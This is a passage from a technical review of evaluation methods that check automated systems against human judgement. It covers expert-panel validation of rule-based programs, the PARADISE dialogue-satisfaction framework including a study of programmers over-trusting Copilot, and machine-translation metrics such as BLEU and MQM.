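| Gives an answer instead of "don't know", and rates other answers instead of declining | 1/6 |
| Is sure when rating other answers | 1/6 |
| Marks their own disguised answer as correct | 1/6 |
| Is sure about that mark | 1/6 |
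| Receives marks of "correct" from colleagues who are sure | 1/3 |

Suppose an expert on a panel of three answers the case, rates the other three answers and is sure about two of them. The expert also marks their own answer correct and is sure of it, but only one of the two colleagues agrees. The estimate is 1/6 + (2/3 × 1/6) + 1/6 + 1/6 + (1/2 × 1/3) ≈ 0.78.

Jantke and colleagues chose these shares because they found no reason to treat one group of evidence as more important than another. They did not fit the shares to data on who had been right in the past. Two-thirds of the estimate comes from the experts' own behaviour, so confidence has a large effect. An expert who is sure of everything gets 0.67 even if every colleague marks their answer as wrong, which is the same score as an expert who never feels sure but stands by an answer that every colleague approves.

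The mark for one's own answer has problems too. Experts may recognise what they wrote, particularly when there are only four answers to choose from. An expert who changes their mind after reading a colleague's better answer also loses a sixth of the scale.

### The weighted average

The validity score for one case is the average rating of the system's answer, with each rating weighted by the rater's competence and certainty:

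*v* = (*k*₁*c*₁*r*₁ + … + *k*ₙ*c*ₙ*r*ₙ) / (*k*₁*c*₁ + … + *k*ₙ*c*ₙ)

Here *k* is an expert's estimated competence, *c* their certainty about the system's answer and *r* their rating of it. The original method allowed only 0 or 1 for certainty, but *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Philippow and colleagues, 2000) lets all three range between 0 and 1. In the following example, one expert accepts the system's answer and two reject it.

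| Expert | Competence | Certainty | Rating | Weight (competence × certainty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |

The validity score is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.15) ≈ 0.55, while the plain mean of the ratings is 0.33. The score would have been 0.50 if C had been fully sure and 0.60 if C had been completely unsure. Testers average the scores over all the cases and call the system valid if the average reaches a minimum they have chosen. If every case went like this one and the minimum was 0.5, the system would pass because of the weights, even though the plain mean is well below the minimum.

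The weights can overturn a majority in this way only if some of its members have expressed doubt or declined to commit. Experts who answer the case, rate everything, stand by their own answers and are always sure have a competence of at least 0.67. If two such experts reject the system's answer, they outweigh a single supporter, whose competence cannot exceed 1, and the score cannot rise above 1 / (1 + 0.67 + 0.67) ≈ 0.43. In practice, the formula mostly reduces the influence of experts who admit they are unsure. That is sensible if experts know their own limits, but nobody checked whether these experts did. The formula is also undefined when every expert is unsure, because all the weights are then zero.

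### Errors that the panel shares

If every expert accepts the same wrong answer, all the ratings are 1 and the validity score is 1, whatever the weights. The weights can also raise the score of a wrong answer that only some experts accept. Suppose two of three experts make the same mistake as the system, the third gives the right answer, and all three are sure of themselves. Each mistaken expert is approved by one of two colleagues and gets a competence of 0.83. The expert who is right is approved by neither colleague and gets 0.67. The system's wrong answer then scores 1.67 / 2.33 ≈ 0.71, slightly more than the unweighted mean of 0.67.

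This happens because the method's only evidence of competence is the experts' own behaviour and their colleagues' agreement. Jantke and colleagues acknowledge that experts cannot detect an error they share with the system, and warn that this is bound to happen when a system's designer also tests it. They advise recruiting, as far as possible, people with opposing views who did not help to build the system.

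An external criterion would be a stronger safeguard where one exists. Gonzalez had worked on a program that diagnosed faults in turbine generators, where an engineer can sometimes open the machine and find out what was wrong. Knauf and colleagues agree that using a system under real conditions for a long period would be the best way to predict its validity. They used a panel instead because testers cannot be sure that every relevant situation will arise in that time, and cannot easily establish whether each response was correct.

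### Repairing the rules

Developers cannot tell from a single average what to fix, so the method also calculates scores for individual outputs and rules. The same formula can score the experts' answers as well as the system's. If one of the experts' answers scores higher than the system's on the cases that a rule decided, Knauf and colleagues call the rule "guilty".

If the same alternative is best in all those cases, the repair procedure replaces the rule's conclusion with it. Otherwise, the procedure splits the rule. For example, if the panel prefers a white wine with Asian-style grilled pork but keeps the red for Western-style, two new rules that also check the cooking style would replace the old one. Testers can then repeat the process on the repaired program. Any mistake that most of the panel shares may end up in the new rules.

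### The trial with seeded errors

Knauf and colleagues tried out part of the method on the Ornithologist. They made 36 versions of the program, each with one deliberate error, and ran the 317 test cases on them. The original program took the place of the experts, so its answers counted as correct. An error counted as found if the faulty version gave a different answer from the original.

The test cases exposed 26 of the 36 errors. Knauf and colleagues concluded that small changes to the procedure would have caught nine of the other ten. The last was an error of omission, which led them to add the 1,063 cases in which the program should not name a bird. These results support the method of choosing test cases, at least for one small program, but not the competence estimates or the weighted average, because no human panel took part and the answer key was perfect.

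Knauf and colleagues also estimated what a full test of the Ornithologist would cost. Three experts would each need about a week to solve 345 cases and another week to rate the answers. With three days of technical work, the total came to $25,800, of which $24,000 was for the experts' time.

### Storing and simulating the experts

The next stage of the work aimed to reduce the demand on experts' time. *Improving AI systems' dependability by utilizing historical knowledge* (Knauf, Tsuruta and colleagues, 2004) notes that the 2002 method used the panel's judgements to repair the rules but did not keep them in a reusable form, so testers might have to ask experts for the same knowledge many times. The paper proposes a database that keeps each test case with its best-rated answer. In later tests, these stored answers are added to the anonymous set of answers if they differ from the system's.

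The current panel still has to rate the stored answers, because knowledge may have changed since the earlier test and because the people responsible for a result must have had the chance to judge everything it is based on (Knauf, Tsuruta and colleagues, 2004, *The Power of Experience*).

They also designed a software agent to stand in for an absent expert. If the expert has solved the case before, the agent repeats their latest answer. If not, it finds the colleague who has most often given the same answers as the expert and copies that colleague's latest answer to the case. It predicts ratings in a similar way.

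Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez, in *Towards Modeling Human Expertise*, tested both ideas with three human experts and a 45-rule wine program. They chose wine partly because the subject had to be entertaining enough for experts to take part without pay. Over four sessions, the experts worked through 42 test cases, many of them more than once. From the second session on, the researchers compared one expert with the agent that simulated that expert.

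| Session | Expert simulated | Same answer | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First | 3 of 14 (21%) | 24 of 49 (49%) |
| 3 | Second | 17 of 28 (61%) | 61 of 98 (62%) |
| 4 | Third | 8 of 28 (29%) | 82 of 122 (67%) |

The agents matched the experts' ratings more often with each session, but each session simulated a different person, so the improvement may have occurred because the later people were easier to predict. If the expert and the agent had each rated half the items correct and half incorrect, 67% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.34.

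The database did little better. In the fourth session, it supplied an otherwise missing answer for 24 of the 28 cases, but only two of these answers were rated best for their case. Neither the database nor the agents could help with a case that no expert had seen before.

When an agent had to rate an answer and the expert had last solved that case themselves, it marked any answer other than the expert's as wrong. This was a fault because the method starts from the premise that *R* allows several acceptable answers to the same input. Knauf and colleagues changed the agents to predict ratings only from earlier ratings, and answers only from earlier answers.

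A deeper problem was that all three experts changed their opinions in a considerable number of cases, so even a perfect record of an expert's past answers would have failed to predict some of the new ones. To tell how much of the mismatch was due to the agents, the researchers would have needed to report how often each expert's new answers matched their earlier ones.

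## Predicting user satisfaction from measured features of a dialogue

Jantke and colleagues set the weights in their competence estimate by hand because they had no grounds for preferring one set to another. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed *PARADISE*, a method for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, which are programs that people talk to in order to get something done, such as finding a train by telephone. The method combines several measures of a conversation into one score, with weights estimated from users' satisfaction ratings. Once enough people have rated their conversations, testers should be able to score new ones without asking users for ratings.

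Walker and colleagues start from Danieli and Gerbino's earlier comparison of two programs that gave out Italian train times. When a caller asked to travel from Torino to Milano, both programs misheard the departure city. Agent A checked directly, asking whether the caller wanted to go from Trento to Milano. Agent B included its guess in its next question, asking what time the caller wanted to leave Merano. Danieli and Gerbino found that A completed more transactions and needed fewer corrections, but its conversations took about twice as long. They had no way to determine whether A's success or B's speed mattered more.

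### Separating the task from the conversation

Testers had often scored such programs by comparing each reply with a prepared answer. This works badly when a conversation can reasonably proceed in many ways, since B would lose marks if the answers were written for A's style of checking. Walker and colleagues instead write the task as a table of attributes and values, which lists the information the caller and the program must exchange.

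| Attribute | Possible values | Correct value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Torino |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Milano |
| Part of day | Morning, evening | Evening |
| Departure time | 6 am, 8 am, 6 pm, 8 pm | 8 pm |

The caller supplies the first three values and the program supplies the departure time. Testers give each user a scenario with known correct values, then compare these with the values exchanged in the conversation. In the sample conversations, A needed 23 utterances to reach the right train and B needed 10. Their completed tables are identical, so they count as equally successful, but A's longer conversation separately lowers its score.

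### Task success and costs

Walker and colleagues measure task success with kappa, the same chance-corrected statistic that testers use for agreement between raters. Here it measures agreement between the completed tables and the correct ones. They illustrate the calculation with hypothetical results for 100 conversations with each agent. Each conversation has four attributes, which gives 400 values per agent. Agent A got 79.5% of them right and agent B 59%.

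Chance agreement depends on how often each value appears in the correct tables. If value *i* appears *t*ᵢ times among *T* values, then

P(chance) = (*t*₁/*T*)² + (*t*₂/*T*)² + … + (*t*ₙ/*T*)²

Milano, for instance, is the correct departure city 30 times, so it contributes (30/400)². The total is 0.079, which gives

κ for A = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) ≈ 0.777

κ for B = (0.59 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) ≈ 0.555

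Correcting for chance lets testers compare programs that do different tasks, because guessing correctly between morning and evening is easier than guessing correctly among four cities. However, this version pools all the attributes, as though "morning" were a possible answer to a question about cities. Walker and colleagues note that pooling can inflate kappa. Calculating chance agreement within each attribute gives an average of about 0.32 and lowers the kappas to roughly 0.70 and 0.40.

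Costs are anything in the conversation that testers want less of, such as utterances, waiting time or repairs (utterances that clear up a misunderstanding). A misunderstanding that the caller corrects does not reduce kappa, because the final table is right, but it adds to the costs. A repair that concerns two attributes counts as half a repair for each.

### The formula and the train example

The score for a conversation is

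Performance = α × N(κ) − (*w*₁ × N(*c*₁) + … + *w*ₙ × N(*c*ₙ))

where α is the weight on success, each *c* is a cost and each *w* is the weight on that cost. N stands for normalisation, which is necessary because kappa cannot exceed 1 while a conversation may have dozens of utterances. It converts each quantity into the number of standard deviations from its average:

N(*x*) = (*x* − mean of *x*) / (standard deviation of *x*)

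In the example, conversations average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, so one with 23 utterances has a normalised length of −0.83.

Linear regression then finds the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the formula's results and the satisfaction ratings. Walker and colleagues demonstrate this on 16 invented users, eight for each agent.

| Average per user | Agent A | Agent B |
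|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (ratings run from 1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27.0 | 10.1 |

The number of utterances turns out not to be a significant predictor, partly because it rises and falls almost in step with the number of repairs (their correlation is 0.91). A second regression without it gives

Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

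which accounts for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. A's better task success adds about 0.10 to its average score, but its extra repairs take off about 0.54, leaving it at −0.44. B has the same amounts with the signs reversed and scores 0.44. B therefore comes out ahead even though it completed the task less well. With so few users, the difference falls short of the usual 5% threshold for significance (p < 0.07), and Walker and colleagues call it only a trend.

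The example demonstrates the arithmetic and is not evidence about the real agents. The invented A needs far more repairs than B, whereas Danieli and Gerbino found that the real A needed fewer. The formula is also not needed to see that these 16 users preferred B, since they gave it an average rating of 3.5, compared with 2.0 for A.

The formula is useful when nobody has rated the conversations, or when testers want to score only part of one. Walker and colleagues apply the same weights to the stretches in which each agent corrects a misheard departure city. Agent B's corrections score 0.45 and agent A's score −0.28, so a designer could combine B's repair method with other parts of A. This assumes that the factors that affect satisfaction over a whole conversation matter in the same proportions within each part. Walker and colleagues say this assumption needs testing.

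### Two telephone services with real users

The following year, *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to two working systems. ELVIS read people their e-mail over the telephone, and TOOT looked up American train times. In one ELVIS task, the user had to find a message from Kim and note the time and place of a meeting.

On a form after each conversation, users stated whether they thought they had completed the task, wrote down the information they had obtained and answered a satisfaction survey. The ELVIS survey had nine questions, including whether the voice was easy to understand, how often the system was slow and whether the person would use it regularly. The researchers added up the answers to get one satisfaction score. The software logged most of the measured features of the dialogue, such as the number of turns and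 requests for help, but the researchers worked out a recognition score by hand, from how often the speech recogniser correctly captured the task information in what the user said.

Predicted satisfaction with ELVIS rose with the recognition score and the user's belief that the task was complete, and fell with elapsed time. Recognition had the largest weight. For TOOT, the recognition score and belief in completion again raised predicted satisfaction, while the number of times the user interrupted the system lowered it. The three weights were fairly similar. Walker and colleagues say these results cast doubt on the common assumption that users care most about efficiency. They suggest that people judge elapsed time poorly but notice the confusion that follows when a system misrecognises their speech.

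The researchers also used the fitted formulas to compare dialogue strategies. One version of ELVIS led the user through a short menu of options, and another let the user lead. The menu version scored higher on average, mainly because the user-led version was harder to learn and recognised speech less accurately, although the gap narrowed with practice. The two versions of TOOT, which presented the trains they found in different ways, had no significant difference in score.

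Real users were much less predictable than the invented ones. In another analysis of ELVIS, *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* (1997), the formula was

Performance = 0.63 × N(recognition score) − 0.32 × N(user turns)

and it accounted for 42% of the variance in satisfaction, compared with 92% in the train example. A later study of TOOT, *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999), reached 55% with recognition, task success and elapsed time. About half of what made some users more satisfied than others was therefore missing from the measures.

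Another weakness of the 1998 formulas is that they rely on a human judgement to predict satisfaction. Users' belief that they had completed the task was a better predictor than kappa, which measured whether they actually had. Users reported this belief on the same form as their satisfaction, and someone in a good mood may answer both questions more generously, which would make the formula fit better without revealing anything about the system. The formulas were also supposed to let testers eventually stop asking users, but testers would still have to ask each caller whether the task was done.

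Kappa, which measures task success, would be no easier to obtain outside the laboratory. Walker and colleagues point out that task success is an objective measure only when the experimenter has set the task. With real callers, someone usually has to judge what they wanted and whether they got it.

There is some evidence that the weights carry over to other systems. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports a test in which researchers fitted a formula to data from ELVIS and used it to predict user satisfaction with two other systems, TOOT and ANNIE, a service for voice dialling and messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the fit was 0.42 for ELVIS, 0.55 for TOOT and 0.36 for ANNIE. However, ELVIS and TOOT shared a speech platform, so their users probably ran into similar problems.

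Walker and colleagues proposed a stricter test, to install a better speech recogniser and see whether satisfaction rose by the amount the formula predicts. They could not run it because they had no better recogniser. Without such an experiment, the weights describe which features accompany satisfaction, and changing one of those features may not change satisfaction by the predicted amount.

### Objections from a weather service

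Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, tested the method while developing a spoken weather service at the University of Ljubljana. They raise several objections to how researchers had applied it, the most serious of which concerns correlated predictors. When predictors rise and fall together, a regression cannot reliably separate their effects on user satisfaction, and small changes in the data can produce large changes in the weights. They recommend dropping one of any two predictors whose correlation is above 0.7.

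The train example shows how much can depend on which measure the analysis drops. If it keeps the number of utterances and drops repairs, the weights become 0.23 on success and 0.81 on utterances, and the formula still accounts for 87% of the variance. B still wins, by 0.41 to −0.41, but the weight on success falls by almost half. This weight therefore depends on which other measures are in the formula, so it is not a fixed measure of how much users care about success.

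Hajdinjak and Mihelič also point out that analysts should normalise the satisfaction ratings as well as the predictors, and convert the predictions back to the original scale. This matters for forecasting an actual rating, but it doesn't affect which system ranks higher.

Another objection concerns the survey. Hajdinjak and Mihelič report Hone and Graham's argument that the questions had no basis in theory or careful research, and that adding up the answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing. A clear synthetic voice, a comfortable pace and an intention to use the service again may well be different things. If so, two users with the same total may have had quite different experiences, and the weights fitted to that total are hard to interpret.

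The last objection is that speech recognition errors affect satisfaction so strongly that they hide the effects of everything else. Hajdinjak and Mihelič therefore ran two experiments in which a hidden person listened to users in place of a speech recogniser. That person also managed the conversation in the first experiment, which had 76 users, but a newly written program managed it in the second, which had 68. The researchers removed about a tenth of the data as outliers and chose predictors from 25 measures.

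| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation managed by | A person | A program |
| Predictors of satisfaction, with weights | Replies that no data were available (−0.69); replies steering the user to data that were available (−0.16) | Share of replies that checked earlier information (−0.30); time per task (−0.23); kappa (+0.18) |
| Variance explained | 58% | 26% |
| Variance explained with outliers included | 44% | 18% |

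The two formulas share no predictors, although the service, the survey and the list of measures were the same. Hajdinjak and Mihelič think the difference is real, and doubt that people merely interpreted the questions differently. They think the new program was better at directing people to available forecasts, so being told that there were no data no longer annoyed them.

Chance may also explain part of the difference. Choosing a few predictors from 25 using data from some 60 or 70 people tends to produce unstable lists, even if the system has not changed. Chance is unlikely to explain the very strong effect of "no data" replies in the first experiment, but it may well account for some of the smaller weights.

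Their own remedy is to add up only the survey questions about the component under test. They chose four questions for the part that manages the conversation, and the variance explained in the second experiment rose from 26% to 46%. But they chose these questions partly because the measures could predict them, which guarantees a better fit. One question they left out was whether people expected to use the service again, which is arguably what a company running it would care about most. The measures explained less than 10% of the variation in those answers in the first experiment.

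In the 1997 paper, Walker and colleagues had already urged caution in applying a formula to other systems or tasks, and recommended fitting it repeatedly to see which factors recurred. They also acknowledged that simply adding up the costs might be wrong. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) supports that doubt with the example of "fatal turns", single exchanges that ruin a conversation. If an assistant handles nine requests well and then deletes the user's mailbox, its average is good but the user is probably dissatisfied. PARADISE would subtract the same amount for a disastrous error as for a trivial one of the same type.

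The 2019 survey also describes an alternative, models that track satisfaction through the conversation. In these models, the user's opinion at each point depends on what has just happened and on their opinion up to then. Users or experts must rate every exchange to fit them, which takes far more human judgement than a single questionnaire at the end.

### Programmers who agreed with wrong answers

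Nearly three decades after the train example, *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) applied PARADISE to an AI coding assistant. Non-functional requirements (NFRs) concern a whole program rather than one particular function. The researchers took 148 of them from HIPAA, a set of American rules on the privacy and security of health records. One requires the system to ensure the integrity of patients' data, which is too vague to test automatically.

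The researchers hired 49 programmers, eight of them for a pilot, to check these requirements against iTrust, a medical records program built for this kind of research. The programmers did this in conversation with GitHub Copilot. For each requirement, Copilot had to assess how fully iTrust met it on a four-level scale, explain why and identify the relevant code. The programmers then rated their agreement with each part of the answer from 1 to 4, where 3 meant "agree". Two experts had separately worked out their own answers and settled their differences by discussion.

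| Part of the answer | Match with the experts | Programmers' mean rating (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| How fully the requirement is met | F1 of 0.381 | 3.27 |
| Reasoning | Text similarity of 0.520 | 3.31 |
| Location of the code | F1 of 0.203 | 3.34 |

F1 combines precision, the share of the assistant's answers that were right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it found. A perfect score is 1. The researchers report a precision of 0.151 and a recall of 0.142 for the location of the code. F1 cannot be higher than the average of these two if all three cover the same cases. The F1 score of 0.203 may therefore be a mistake or come from a different set of cases, but accuracy was poor by any of these figures.

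The programmers nevertheless agreed with the assistant more than 90% of the time. For example, one requirement was that the system have procedures for creating passwords. The assistant pointed to a file that resets passwords, which is a different function, and the participant strongly agreed.

The ratings and the F1 scores are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The experts' answers are also human judgements, and F1 treats a near miss on the four-level scale as a complete error. Still, a competent judge should rarely endorse code locations that are usually wrong. The researchers had screened participants for a degree in computer science or mathematics and a job in software engineering, but neither requires knowledge of health privacy rules or iTrust, so a wrong answer could easily have seemed plausible to them.

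### What 32 conversations can establish

To find out what did satisfy the programmers, Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues fitted a PARADISE formula to 32 conversations. Their procedure followed much of Hajdinjak and Mihelič's advice. They normalised the satisfaction scores, removed predictors with correlations above 0.7, and started with the 21 that remained. They then dropped the least useful predictor, fitted the formula again and repeated this until all the survivors were significant:

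N(satisfaction) = −0.583 × N(words per response) − 0.485 × N(information-giving turns) + 0.422 × N(proactive turns)

Programmers were more satisfied when the assistant wrote shorter replies, spent fewer turns giving information and took the initiative more often. Task success was the last predictor dropped (p = 0.134). Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that correctness did not drive satisfaction.

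The regression covers too few conversations to support that conclusion. A p-value of 0.134 means that a link at least this strong would appear about 13% of the time if task success had no effect. That neither establishes an effect nor rules one out. With 32 conversations, even a simple test would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about 40% of the time. The published figures also imply that dropping task success reduced the variance explained from 42% to about 37%, a noticeable loss.

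Starting with 21 predictors makes matters worse. The full formula explained 73% of the variance, but 21 columns of random numbers would explain 21/31, or about 68%, on average. When the full formula fits only slightly better than random numbers would, removing predictors from it can easily discard a real one and keep a false one.

It is also unclear what "task success" measured. Its values ran from 0.55 to 1.80, although kappa cannot exceed 1, and its average of 0.95 is hard to reconcile with the low accuracy scores. If it did not measure whether the assistant was right, we can conclude little about correctness from its removal from the formula.

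The three surviving predictors are also uncertain. The number of information-giving turns correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so users may have disliked long conversations regardless of what the assistant did in them. Of the 36 proactive turns, 12 came from a single conversation, which could have strongly influenced that predictor's weight.

The mismatch between ratings and accuracy is much better supported because it does not depend on the regression. It comes from comparing the programmers' ratings with the experts' answers across the requirements. The average rating was significantly above "agree" on all three parts.

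### Satisfaction as a target

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn developers not to optimise an assistant against their formula, because they think this would make its wrong answers more convincing but no more accurate. Developers could raise the score by making replies shorter and more proactive, without correcting any mistakes. User approval has also misled developers in at least one real release decision, which a later section covers.

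In 1998, Walker and colleagues recommended using a PARADISE formula to score conversations so that a dialogue system could learn from the scores. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011) describes how this worked for ELVIS. In 219 conversations with 73 users, the system chose at random among several ways of taking the initiative, reading messages and summarising folders. The formula scored each conversation, and a learning algorithm used the scores to find which choices led to the best results.

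The ELVIS researchers knew that satisfaction alone was not enough, since a system that pleases its users still fails if it doesn't help them complete their tasks. Including task success in the formula does not solve this problem, because the regression weights success only to the extent that it helps predict satisfaction. If users cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, success will get little or no weight, however much it matters to them in the end.

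This was probably less of a problem for ELVIS. A caller who asked for Kim's message and heard one from Lee would usually notice, so errors tended to lower satisfaction. The programmers had no similar way to notice when the assistant named the wrong file, and a hospital that relied on their judgement might discover the mistake only after a breach of patients' data.

Testers can deal with this by keeping accuracy out of the regression. They could set a minimum score against the experts' answers and use satisfaction only to choose among the systems that reach it. The minimum would still be a judgement, but the testers would have to state it, and a pleasant manner could not make up for wrong answers. The 1997 paper describes a case in which satisfaction would still be needed after such a check. A slow local train and an express receive the same kappa score if both match the request, which Walker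 and colleagues count as a limitation of their measure of success.

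## Checking machine translation metrics against human ratings

Walker and colleagues fitted PARADISE to users' ratings so that testers could later score conversations nobody had rated. Machine translation researchers use ratings in a similar way, but they check the result publicly every year. People rate a large set of translations, a program called a metric scores the same set, and the researchers measure how closely the scores follow the ratings. The human ratings serve as the expected result in this test of the metric. If the scores follow them closely enough, developers use the metric instead of people to score new translations.

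A sentence usually has many good translations, so nobody can list them all. Asking people to rate every new version of a program is also impractical, because a careful human evaluation can take weeks or months and developers want to know the effect of each day's changes.

### BLEU and word overlap

The best-known metric is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM (2002) proposed as an automatic "understudy" for human judges. It compares a machine translation with one or more reference translations written by people.

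It starts with the share of the translation's words that also occur in a reference. A word counts only as often as it occurs in any single reference, since otherwise a translation consisting of "the" seven times would get full marks. If the reference contains "the" twice, that translation scores 2 out of 7. BLEU then calculates the same share for sequences of two, three and four words, which reward correct word order, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. Finally, it reduces the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference, because a program could otherwise do well by producing only the few words it was sure of:

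BLEU = penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the four shares. The penalty is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if it is shorter, where *r* is the reference's length and *c* is the translation's length.

Suppose the reference translation is "The report describes the economy of East Asia". One program produces "The report describes the East Asian economy", and another produces "The report describes the economy of East Africa".

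| | "… the East Asian economy" | "… the economy of East Africa" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 6 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
| Two-word sequences | 3 of 6 | 6 of 7 |
| Three-word sequences | 2 of 5 | 5 of 6 |
| Four-word sequences | 1 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Length penalty | 0.87 | 1 |
| **BLEU** | **0.39** | **0.84** |

The first translation is correct and the second names the wrong continent, yet the second scores more than twice as high. Papineni and colleagues knew about this weakness and illustrated it with the phrase "East Asian economy". They intended BLEU to be calculated from the pooled counts of a whole test set, and expected such mismatches to cancel out if several translators with different styles had written the references. That is plausible for occasional mismatches, but it works less well for a system that habitually rephrases, since it loses marks in sentence after sentence.

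"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" tests the metric on five sets of translations from Chinese into English, three by commercial programs and two by people. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rated 250 translations from 1 to 5. BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings. BLEU also ranked the two programs with the closest scores in the same order as the judges.

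These correlations are weaker evidence for BLEU than they look. Each rests on only five points, and the human translators' BLEU scores (0.19 and 0.26) were far above the programs' (at most 0.09). Many cruder measures would also have correlated strongly. The English speakers, whose ratings BLEU matched best, judged only readability and fluency, so they would have had no reason to mark down "East Africa".

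### The yearly WMT tasks

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) made it routine to check metrics against human ratings. It has evaluated translation systems since 2006 and metrics since 2007 (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*). Teams translate the same texts with their systems, and people rate the results. Developers of metrics then submit scores for the same translations, and the organisers calculate how well the scores agree with the ratings. At the system level, they check whether a metric ranks the translation systems as the raters do. At the segment level, they check whether, given two translations of the same sentence or passage, it gives the higher score to the one the raters preferred.

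WMT uses the ratings to rank translation systems and to judge metrics, so a fault in the ratings distorts both results. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes how WMT has changed its rating method several times. In 2006, raters used five-point scales for fluency, which is how natural a translation sounds, and adequacy, which is how much of the meaning it keeps. From 2008 to 2016, they ranked translations against each other. In 2017, WMT adopted direct assessment, in which a rater scores each translation from 0 to 100, mainly for adequacy.

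Some raters are stricter than others, so the organisers also normalised each rater's scores, as PARADISE does with its measures. This corrects for differences in strictness, but not for a rater's lack of knowledge. To save money, WMT relied largely on researchers and crowd workers (people recruited online for small paid tasks).

### Marking errors by type and severity

Freitag and colleagues proposed that professional translators mark the errors in a translation instead of rating it with a number. They adapted Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two EU-funded projects. The rater highlights each error and assigns it a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. A fixed table of weights then converts the marks into a penalty.

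| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled for the rater to separate the errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark (a matter of taste) | 0 |

Raters mark at most five errors in a segment, so the penalty runs from 0 to 25. The final score is the average over the raters.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano", which means "We don't speak Italian" but is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A rater using MQM might mark "Spanish" and "I" as major mistranslations and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error, for a score of 5 + 5 + 0.1 = 10.1. A second rater who considers "I" a minor error would arrive at 6.1. Raters can still disagree under MQM, but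 a reader can see that these two disagree about how serious the pronoun error is, which overall scores of 25 and 40 out of 100 would not reveal.

Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. They settled on 5 because it gave the best balance between separating the systems and producing the same ranking when they resampled the data. This choice makes the combined score more reliable, but it isn't evidence that a major error harms a reader five times as much as a minor one. A hospital translating dosage instructions might want a much larger ratio.

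### How professional translators changed the ranking

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to WMT 2020 translations of 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Six professional translators, all native speakers of the target language, worked on each language pair, and three of them marked each segment with the whole document in view. They rated ten sets of translations for each pair, including three human translations for German and two for English. The following table compares the original WMT ranking for German with the MQM ranking.

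| Translation into German | Original WMT rank | MQM rank | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P (a heavily reworded translation) | 10 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT, the best program under MQM | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |

The change was greater for Chinese. WMT's crowd workers had rated only one human translation and ranked it last of nine, whereas the professionals ranked both human translations above every program. The WMT and MQM rankings were negatively correlated.

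The two evaluations differed in more than the raters' expertise. WMT had collected less than one usable rating per segment, and its raters for Chinese compared each translation with an English reference without seeing the original. Freitag and colleagues therefore also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate translations on the same simple scale from 0 to 6. The professionals again ranked every human translation above the output of every program. The crowd workers ranked the reworded German translation fifth and one of the human translations from Chinese seventh, so expertise mattered even when both groups used the same scale.

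Professionals using the simple scale produced almost the same system ranking as MQM, which suggests that the choice of judges affected the ranking more than the marking of individual errors did. The two methods' scores matched much less closely for single segments, where MQM's extra detail may justify the extra work.

Freitag and colleagues treat the professionals' preference for human translations as a sign that the method works. This assumes that the human translations were better, which was reasonable for the programs of 2020 but is not an independent check on the ratings. The professionals also differed in strictness. Although they rated similar amounts of text from every system, the strictest rater for Chinese gave an average penalty of 6.27 and the most lenient gave 3.50.

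When the new MQM ratings replaced the original human ratings as the standard, the metrics' average system-level correlation with the raters rose from 0.54 to 0.88 for German and from 0.32 to 0.55 for Chinese, although the 0.55 is not statistically significant. Almost every metric agreed with MQM better than the original ratings did. The metrics had not changed, so much of their apparent error came from errors in the original ratings.

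Those averages cover only machine translations. When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations, the average rank correlation with MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese. The metrics could be used to compare programs, but they did not score the human translations highest, even though those were the best.

### Pairwise accuracy

Developers mostly use a metric to choose between two systems, so from 2021 to 2023 WMT scored metrics by pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the raters do. Suppose the raters and a metric score four systems as follows.

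| System | Raters' MQM penalty (lower is better) | Metric's score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 84 |
| B | 2.0 | 78 |
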